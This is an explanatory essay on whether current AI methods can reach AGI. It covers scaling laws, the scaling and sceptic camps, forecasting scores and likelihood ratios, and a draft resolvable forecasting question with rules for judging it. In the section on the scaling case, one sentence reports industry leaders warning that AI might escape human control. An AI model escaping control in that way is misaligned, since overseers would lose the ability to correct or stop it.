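# How to judge whether current AI methods can reach transformative capability

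## The dispute and the people on each side

AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether current methods can produce systems that do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Many call that level transformative capability or artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions of both terms vary. In the *current paradigm*, developers train a large neural network on huge datasets, refine it by reinforcement learning, and then let it reason and use tools while it answers. People who hold the *scaling view* expect these methods to be enough, given more computing power and incremental improvements. *Paradigm sceptics* think a fundamentally new approach will be needed.

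*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". It also notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. More data alone is therefore unlikely to end the dispute. The two sides also have to state their expectations as numbers and compare them with what happens.

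### How the current paradigm works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it. At every point, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The *loss*, which measures the network's error, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if *p* was 0.5 and 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. An optimisation algorithm shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens.

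In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a power law as developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute (the total computation that goes into training). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the subject, traces the influence of this *scaling law* to its range. It holds over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can predict from small, cheap models how a large and expensive one will do. In its basic form the law is

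L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−α)

where C is compute and a is a constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls L∞ the loss floor and α the return-to-scale exponent. Take a floor of 1.7, an exponent of 0.15 and a starting loss of 2.70, which are invented figures of a realistic size. Ten times the compute brings the loss to 2.41, a hundred times to 2.20 and a thousand times to 2.05. Each tenfold step removes the same 29% of the remaining distance to the floor, but the drop in the loss itself shrinks from 0.29 to 0.21 to 0.15. Someone who watches only the loss will see progress fading while the law holds exactly.

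Ignoring the floor has also misled researchers. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits without it badly underestimate the exponent. In the example above, a straight line through the first two points on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.15. In the same study, power laws had about a tenth of the error of exponential curves when model size varied, and about a twenty-fourth when the amount of data varied. This matters to the dispute because an exponential approach to the floor would use up the available gains much sooner.

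Researchers have had to correct the scaling laws. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a bigger network and more data. Kaplan's team advised growing the network much faster than the dataset. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much data, and Chinchilla performed better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. The paper's own experiments were more encouraging. They found that the laws hold even at a few million parameters, provided that researchers tune the training rigorously and extrapolate with care. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical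 model, with different slopes in different regimes, and warns against reading it as a universal theorem.

Pretraining produces a network that continues text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person or another model that has learned people's preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can be a program that checks whether the answer is right. After such training, a model can write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, drop an approach that fails, and use tools such as a search engine or a proof checker. It then uses extra compute on each question at run time. The scaling laws above describe the pretraining loss and do not directly measure what these later stages add.

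### RAND's three groups

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion on AGI into three archetypes.

| Group | What its members expect | When | People RAND associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Present architectures, more compute and AI-assisted research lead to AGI | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Dario Amodei, Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Paradigm shift advocates | Deep learning is a sound basis, but AGI needs significant work beyond scaling | Mid-2030s to 2040s; at the sceptical end, 2050s or later | Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus |
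| Economic sceptics | Capabilities may come soon, but the economy absorbs them slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

The typology is an interpretation of the literature, not a survey of it. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND staff directed the models and checked their work. Kokotajlo and Narayanan, whose positions in this table are far apart, both gave feedback.

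RAND's middle group includes more than the paradigm sceptics. The members closest to the scaling view expect targeted improvements in architecture to close the gap, and these are hard to distinguish from the incremental improvements that the scaling view already allows. How much novelty counts as a new paradigm is a matter of definition, and the two sides have to agree on it before they can make a bet.

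### The case for scaling

People who hold the scaling view point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason for the laws to fail at any particular size. As networks grew, they also became competent in many fields at once, including coding, medicine and general knowledge. Supporters of scaling take this as a sign that the networks are learning something general. They also think synthetic data and better training methods can fill the gap if good human text runs short.

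Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, adds a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at coding and research help to produce the next generation of models, which are better at both. Kokotajlo, a forecaster, and his colleagues worked out this loop in most detail in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that runs from the systems of that time through automated AI research to rapid gains. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and in January 2026 he predicted performance at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. By October 2026, he and Sam Altman of OpenAI were warning that AI might escape human control, and the American industry was debating whether to slow down, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

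The scaling view has two weaknesses. First, nobody knows a reason for the regularity to stop, but that is weak support because nobody has a full theory of why it holds. Second, the firms that spend most on AI often have the boldest timelines. Sarma and colleagues point out that these firms' forecasts and investments reinforce each other, so the forecasts are not independent confirmation. But the scaling view is also more robust than it first looks, because if today's methods produce good AI researchers, those systems might find whatever ingredient is missing. Some sceptics reply that inventing a new architecture takes conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make, so people would have to make them first.

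### The case of the paradigm sceptics

LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award, led AI research at Meta for twelve years and then left to found AMI Labs with a reported $1 billion in initial funding. He told an audience in Paris in July that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

The best-known argument for this is a calculation that LeCun repeated in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At about three bytes a token, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone, as much raw data as the largest models get from text.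 LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

The calculation shows that the two quantities of bytes are about equal, but that isn't enough to establish the conclusion. One moment of vision is almost the same as the next, so a megabyte of it may contain far less new information than a megabyte of text. People blind from birth also develop ordinary human intelligence without any visual input. Finally, the argument only addresses training on text, and developers can train the same kind of network on images and video.

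LeCun also questions what language models learn from their training. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that can "understand, predict and act" in the physical world, in the wording of Jo (2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). A language model predicts the next token. The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which AMI Labs is pursuing, instead turns its observations into an abstract representation and predicts the representation of what comes next, so it can ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

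In 2024 LeCun expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer. That range overlaps with the scaling maximalists' dates, so when someone expects human-level AI to arrive is a poor guide to which camp they belong to.

Other sceptics think current methods lack something else. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate people, whereas an intelligent system should learn continually from the results of its own actions. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing abstract reasoning, proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that measure, skill gained from huge amounts of training data is little evidence of intelligence.

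Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, has had to deal with the recent evidence that most challenges his view. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a strong form of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, is an ironic reference to a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, which described language models as systems that match patterns in their training text without comprehension.

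In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but denies that it brings AGI. He argues that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business, in his view, have nothing comparable, and their answers can rarely be proved. He likens the achievement to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which generalised to little else. Six weeks earlier, after OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results, Marcus (2026) had left open in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* whether they were a legitimate step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where a machine can check the work.

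The chess comparison is weak, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use the models behind the proof for all sorts of work. The point about checking is stronger. LeCun said in Seoul that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated. Two leading sceptics thus make nearly the same exception, for fields where a computer can grade the answer. If they are right, progress in those fields should carry over poorly to others, and researchers can test whether it does.

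### Economic sceptics

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is part of a different argument, about how quickly new capabilities will change the economy. Sarma and colleagues place the pair among people who doubt that the change will be quick, whatever those capabilities turn out to be. A firm has to reorganise its work before it gains much from a new tool, regulators have to approve uses, and workers or voters may resist. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector.

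The measurements RAND collected are consistent with slow diffusion but don't prove it. In a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used early-2025 AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of the Danish labour market found minimal effects through early 2024. Both results concern systems far behind those of late 2026, and even a transformative technology would start slowly. Advocates of rapid diffusion reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that a sufficiently capable system could help its users overcome the obstacles to adoption.

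A person can accept every claim of the scaling view and still be an economic sceptic. RAND gives the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045; both may be right. Public debate often merges doubt about the technology with doubt about its economic effects. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which maps opinion on AI and work, describes a "patient" group whose members expect both that limits in the current technology will hold back progress and that firms will adopt it slowly. Such people may well exist, but combining the two expectations makes slow adoption look like evidence of the technology's limits, when it may have other causes.

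Marcus (2026) argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that training costs too much, profits remain elusive and the systems are still unreliable, but concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than expected. Unreliability counts directly against the current paradigm, while thin profits count against it only indirectly, by threatening the funding for further scaling.

### Continued gains and sufficiency

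Two claims run together in most versions of the scaling view. One is that more compute and data will go on yielding gains. The other is that those gains will add up to transformative capability. Unless today's systems are already there, the scaling view needs both, so its probability is a product:

P(scaling view) = P(gains continue) × P(gains suffice, given that they continue)

Someone who is 90% sure that gains will continue, and thinks there is an even chance that those gains will be enough to reach transformative capability, should give the scaling view a 45% probability. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, separated the two claims in November 2025, when he wrote that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

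Much of the evidence bears on only one factor. The scaling laws support continued gains, while the limited supply of text is evidence against them. RAND cites one estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public human text between 2026 and 2032. Whether those gains would be enough for transformative capability depends on other things, such as whether a model can handle problems unlike those in its training. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which models failed at such problems. They add that both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so a further rise would do little to show which side is right.

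The loss does not settle sufficiency either, because nobody has a formula that converts it into ability. Steady improvement can also look sudden. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single error spoils it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that many apparent jumps in ability became steady curves when researchers scored the probabilities that models gave to answers instead of counting right and wrong answers. A model can therefore have an ability despite a low benchmark score, and a jump in the score may come from gradual improvement rather than a new ability.

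### Scores and likelihood ratios

A *probability forecast* assigns a probability to an event with a date and a rule for deciding whether it has happened, such as a 70% chance that an AI system passes a named test by the end of 2027. One outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good, so evaluators look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, for example if 14 out of 20 events given a 70% chance happen.

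A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose five of ten events happen. Someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will happen. Giving 90% to the five that happen and 10% to the rest would be slightly underconfident but far more useful.

The *Brier score* rewards both qualities. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The uninformative forecaster scores 0.25 and the other one 0.01. Some authors add the squares for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a person believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)²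 + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest at *p* = *q*.

The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero at best and otherwise negative. The loss used to train language models is the average log score with its sign reversed. Like the Brier score, the log score rewards honest forecasts, but it penalises forecasts that were nearly certain and wrong much more heavily. If one sceptic gave 1% to an event that then happened and another gave 0.01%, their Brier scores would be almost the same, 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log scores would be −4.6 and −9.2. A forecast of 0% would score minus infinity. The choice of rule matters in this dispute because some people on each side are nearly certain.

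A *likelihood ratio* measures how far an observation should move someone's opinion on the main question. It is the probability of the observation on one view divided by its probability on the other. Suppose the scaling view implies a 60% chance of some result and the sceptical view implies 20%. If the result comes in, the ratio is 3, and everyone should multiply their odds on the scaling view by 3. Someone who gave that view a 20% chance goes from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. Someone who started at 80% moves to 92%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, and they still disagree. If the two views had implied 95% and 90%, as they might for another rise in benchmark scores, the ratio would be 1.06 and the first person would move only from 20% to 21%.

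The difference between two forecasters' log scores on a question is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. If one gave the actual result 60% and the other 20%, the ratio is 3 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. Over a series of questions, the differences add up and the ratios multiply, provided each new probability already takes the earlier answers into account.

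## Stating the question so that it can be settled

The question "Can current methods get there?" can't be answered until people agree on what counts as getting there, which methods are current, and by when. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI might have come with this model, according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* adds that Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI but argued instead from the ten tasks in a public bet. More test results would not have settled this argument, because the participants had never agreed which results would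 count.

### The target

How the target is defined can by itself decide the answer. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological test profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without data on whether AI had replaced workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence, but the definitions clearly measure different things.

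The table compares six targets. The first two come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The other four are Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI, two questions on AGI from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and a test proposed in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) and modelled on those that psychologists give to people.

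| Target | What has to happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | A single leftover task blocks it |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Readers confuse it with adoption |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | It depends on the economy as well as the technology |
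| Metaculus, weak AGI | One system passes a Turing test, a language puzzle test, a school exam and an Atari game | Its tests are narrow and old |
| Metaculus, strong AGI | One system passes a harder Turing test, assembles a model car and reaches set scores in knowledge and programming | It needs a robot |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A system matches a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains | The total score hides gaps |

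Transformative AI is a poor target for this dispute, despite the similar name, because it is defined by its effect on the world rather than by a system's ability. Forecasters often take it to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. If the world economy grows at 3% a year, that would mean growth of 30% a year, and the economy would double in under three years instead of 23. Someone can reject such a forecast on economic grounds without doubting current methods.

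The Metaculus questions are easier to settle but set a narrower target. The page for Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, shows that in October 2025 the platform's forecasters expected weak AGI in October 2027 and strong AGI in June 2033. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who said that by February 2026 only one of the four criteria for weak AGI, the Atari game, was still unmet. But he credited the other three to three different models, and the question requires one system to pass all four.

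The ten-domain test is arguably a better measure of general ability. Each domain counts for 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with that same zero and still be badly impaired. The total also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. The test deliberately leaves out specialised job skills, so a perfect score would not show that a system can do most economically valuable work.

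### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered the question on high-level machine intelligence and 774 the one on full automation of labour. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves for each question. The average reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

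Neither date is the median respondent's answer, though people often call both dates medians. People who think an event very unlikely have a large effect on an average of curves. If 45% of respondents gave full automation almost no chance this century, the average could reach 50% only when the other 55% gave it an average probability of about 91%.

A gap of 69 years is strange, because an occupation consists largely of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. The gap also existed in 2016, when the average forecast reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put a 50% chance of full automation 122 years away. Grace's team does not know the cause but suggests several. Respondents asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named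 a job they expected to be among the last automated. These concrete examples may have made full automation look harder. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Some respondents may also have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks.

Other respondents may have been thinking of adoption, although both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment. They also list an older survey's less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence, which requires only that a system do the work of most professions as well as a typical person.

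A sceptic who cites 2116 and a scaling advocate who cites 2047 may therefore be citing researchers with the same expectations. To prevent this, a question has to state whether physical work counts, whether a system has to do whole jobs or separate tasks, and whether anyone has to be using it. A 2019 survey partly did this. Its target, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces, was a set of machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The 90% threshold allows the target to be met even if machines can't do one of the tasks well, the fixed year keeps the standard from rising as workers get better tools, and O*NET, a US government database, supplies the list of tasks.

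### The boundary of the paradigm

If a system reaches the target, each camp can still claim to have been right, depending on what it counts as the current paradigm. Five cases are likely to be disputed.

People could disagree about whether even reinforcement learning on reasoning, which looks like the easiest case, is a current method. Scaling advocates count it as current because every leading developer uses it. Someone who said in 2022 that pretraining on text would never be enough could call it the missing ingredient. Sutton's complaint about imitation applies less to a model that has learned mostly from graded attempts, so such a sceptic could say that the field had adopted the sceptic's view.

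The camps disagree more sharply about code execution and proof checkers. Scaling advocates see these as tools, like an accountant's calculator. Marcus has long argued for hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbolic reasoning, and a language model working with a proof checker resembles one. It helps to ask who built the symbolic part. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the model had access to a programming environment, it wrote its own search algorithms and planners for each unfamiliar puzzle game it played. A reasoning engine that engineers designed and built into the system would be much better evidence for Marcus's position.

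Sceptics and scaling advocates also disagree about what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long inputs and document search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide the lack of a real memory. A scaling advocate would answer that a worker with good notes is still a competent worker. These workarounds can greatly affect scores. In ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions), Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored at most 62.7%. When the harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, the model scored up to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, on an earlier model, treats such choices as ordinary engineering that commercial developers do for every model. A system that keeps adjusting its own parameters as it works would be harder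 to classify. Hendrycks's team suggests that a true long-term memory might take this form. A small add-on to an existing network could provide it, so scaling advocates would consider it a minor upgrade, while sceptics would consider it the breakthrough they had been waiting for.

"World model" has two meanings in this dispute. Marcus uses it for symbolic models. During the puzzle games, Astra wrote down the objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. A scaling advocate can reply that nobody programmed the notation and that a large network came up with it after ordinary training. LeCun uses the term for his alternative to language models, which predicts abstract representations. But his group at Meta built versions of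 it as transformers and pretrained them on video, so it belongs to the "current paradigm" if that means any large network pretrained on huge datasets. The definition of the paradigm therefore has to specify what the network learns to predict.

The last case is a new architecture that a current model invents. Scaling advocates would be right to say that current methods got there, and sceptics would be right to say that something new was needed. A researcher might give a 30% chance that today's methods reach the target by some date, 20% that they reach it through an architecture an AI invents, 20% that people invent the missing piece, and 30% that nobody gets there. She could honestly put the chance that current methods get there at 30% or 50%, depending on whether she counts the AI-invented architecture, so the two routes need separate outcomes. It will be hard to establish whether people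 or an AI invented the architecture, though. In February 2026 OpenAI already described a model as "instrumental in creating itself", a phrase that could cover anything from fixing bugs to having the central idea.

The camps have to settle these cases before the evidence comes in. Suppose that before Astra's release, each camp had estimated the chance that a language model would build useful symbolic models without a purpose-built component, and that sceptics had said 10% and scaling advocates 60%. The likelihood ratio would have been 6 in favour of the scaling advocates. If each side instead decides afterwards that it had expected the result, the ratio is about 1 and the release does little to settle the dispute.

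### The date

Without a deadline, the scaling view can never be proved wrong, because its supporters can always ask for more compute. A very distant deadline is hardly better. For example, the Metaculus question on weak AGI can stay open until 2200.

The parties also have to agree which event their dates refer to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in products and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. The first stage is the relevant one for a dispute about methods, but outsiders can't observe it. The first public demonstration is a usable substitute, though it comes somewhat later.

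The format of a question about dates also changes the answers. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents named the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 for those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave them equal weight. Anyone comparing a sceptic's forecast with a scaling advocate's should at least ask both in the same format.

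A missed deadline doesn't show that the sceptics were right. Current methods may have been too weak, or a war, a law or a shortage of money may have stopped developers from scaling them.

### A sample question

The following draft puts these choices together. Its thresholds are open to negotiation.

*By 31 December 2035, will an AI system be able to do at least 90% of non-physical paid work as well as the median worker, and if so, which methods will have produced it?*

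1. The judges take the edition of O*NET in force on 1 January 2027. They remove tasks that need physical work and tasks that law or custom reserves for people. From the rest they draw 300 tasks at random, with each occupation's chance proportional to its total wages.
2. After the developer has frozen the system, practitioners write five new assignments for each task. The system completes them, and so do workers of median skill without AI tools. Graders who do not know whose work they are reading compare the results. The system passes a task if they rate its work at least as good on three of the five assignments, and it needs 270 passes.
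3. The system also does 20 randomly drawn non-physical jobs for three months each. In at least 18 of them, the employer has to rate its work as at least equal to that of a median employee.
4. The same system, with the same parameters, tools and instructions at the outset, does everything. Nobody modifies it for a particular task after the draw, though it may learn from its own work. Running it costs no more than the wages for the same work.
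5. The system counts as a product of current methods if its core is a neural network that developers pretrained to predict data such as text, images or video and then refined by reinforcement learning. It may use code, proof checkers, search and notes, and may update its parameters by ordinary training. It counts as new if its core learned mainly to predict abstract representations, if engineers built in a symbolic reasoning engine, or if it relies on any other component that no released general-purpose model used before 2027.
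6. The question has four possible outcomes. In outcome A, a system passes with current methods alone. In B, it passes with a new component whose central idea came from an AI that current methods produced. In C, it passes with a new component that people devised. In D, no system passes in public by the deadline. The question is void if outcome D follows three consecutive years in which war, law or a financial crisis kept the largest training runs below their 2026 size.

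Several of these rules have precedents. The expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also uses a 90% threshold, but compares the system with the 90th percentile of professionals and allows it to cost five times as much as a person. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a question on an AI research benchmark, limits compute to what a human worker's wages could buy and adjusts or disqualifies scores if test material has leaked into the training data. The three-month jobs are included because of the gap between tasks and occupations, and because they would expose a system that cannot remember its work from the week before.

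Chance has little effect on the result with a sample of 300. A system that can do 87% of the work would reach 270 passes about 7% of the time, and one that can do 93% would reach it about 98% of the time.

### Two ways the draft could fail

A developer could game the question through the harness. O*NET is public, so the developer could write detailed instructions and scripts for every task in it before freezing the system. These would count as part of the system, so a model with modest general ability might pass. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the vendor's own harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. To guard against this kind of gaming, the parties could add 60 tasks from outside the database, have practitioners keep them secret until the test, and require nearly the same pass rate on them.

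The draft could also favour the sceptics in a way it was not meant to. Suppose a developer introduces a slightly more efficient network layer in 2031, and a system that relies on it passes in 2033. No released model used that layer before 2027, so the outcome is C and the sceptics win, although the scaling view always allowed for incremental improvements. One solution is to count a component as new only if it improves the model more than a tenfold increase in compute would. Developers can estimate this on small models. With the scaling exponent of 0.15 used earlier, ten times the compute removes 29% of the distance to the loss floor, so a component that removes less than that would count as incremental. This test is imperfect because a component that gave a model lasting memory might barely affect the pretraining loss. For such components, the judges would have to compare working systems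 with and without them.

### Choosing the judge

A metric is the easiest way to settle a question and the easiest to check, but somebody else usually controls it. After a trader wrote Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, the test's scoring rules changed, and the trader adopted the new, more generous ones. A metric can also disappear. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* notes that nobody runs the competition behind one of the weak AGI criteria any more. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), a separate question that depended directly on that prize, resolved as "Ambiguous". A single number can also hide the conditions of the test. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same comparison, then explains that the two scores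 came from different harnesses.

A named arbiter can handle cases that the rules did not foresee, but the outcome then depends on one person's judgement and motives. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether its author will feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which traders can only guess. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolves as "yes" if either of two researchers who disagreed about the odds acknowledges success. Taken literally, this rule lets the one who expected success settle the matter alone. Developers are the worst arbiters, yet a confident and credible statement by the system's developers is one of the three ways to resolve the strong AGI question, which is quoted in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Brockman's remark in September shows how soon a developer may be ready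 to make such a statement.

A panel vote reduces the effect of any one member's bias, but the members still disagree about the issue the question was meant to settle. If they are unnamed, the question is hardly worth answering. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* refused to bet more because the outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts", whom he considered biased. Forecasters also have to predict the panel's opinion, which may differ from the facts.

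OpenAI and Microsoft had a large financial interest in defining AGI precisely, but they did not find a definition they wanted to keep. Their partnership gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. A 2023 agreement reportedly measured AGI by the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any announcement of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they gave up on judging AGI and tied their payments and licences to fixed dates.

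The sample question needs a metric and a panel. Blind grading can decide whether a system has reached the target, but classifying its methods takes judgement, so each camp should appoint two panel members and those four should choose a fifth. The panel will need confidential access to the system because developers publish little about how their models work, a complaint Marcus made about Astra. Before anyone gives a probability, each member should separately classify a dozen existing systems, including Astra with each of its harnesses. Where the members disagree, the parties can still change the question's wording.

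## Asking experts for their probabilities

Even when a question is well worded, the answers depend on which experts a researcher asks and how those experts arrive at their probabilities. AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly. *Structured elicitation* is a set of procedures for getting more out of expert judgement than an opinion poll does.

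### The steps of an elicitation

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at RAND in the 1950s. Experts answer in private, a facilitator sends everyone the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers, often over several rounds. The newer IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Suppose a researcher applies it to the sample question above. Outcome A, the first of four, is that a system passes the test with current methods alone.

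The researcher first chooses the panel. A random sample is best for finding out what a profession thinks. To judge a dispute, it makes more sense to invite equal numbers from each camp and add some good forecasters with no stake in the result. When opinion is divided, the panel's makeup strongly affects the average. If ten scaling advocates give outcome A 80% and ten sceptics give it 10%, the average is 45%. With five advocates and fifteen sceptics holding the same views, it is 27.5%.

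The next step is to test the wording by asking a few people to explain the question in their own words. Grace's team tested its new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students.

Each panellist then studies the evidence alone and writes down the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best estimate for every outcome. Starting with the extremes makes people consider how they might be wrong before they settle on a number. These first estimates have to be private because averaging cancels unrelated errors but not shared ones. If 25 people each miss by about 20 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, their average misses by about 4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone has read the same essay, the average misses by about 14, and adding a thousand more people hardly helps.

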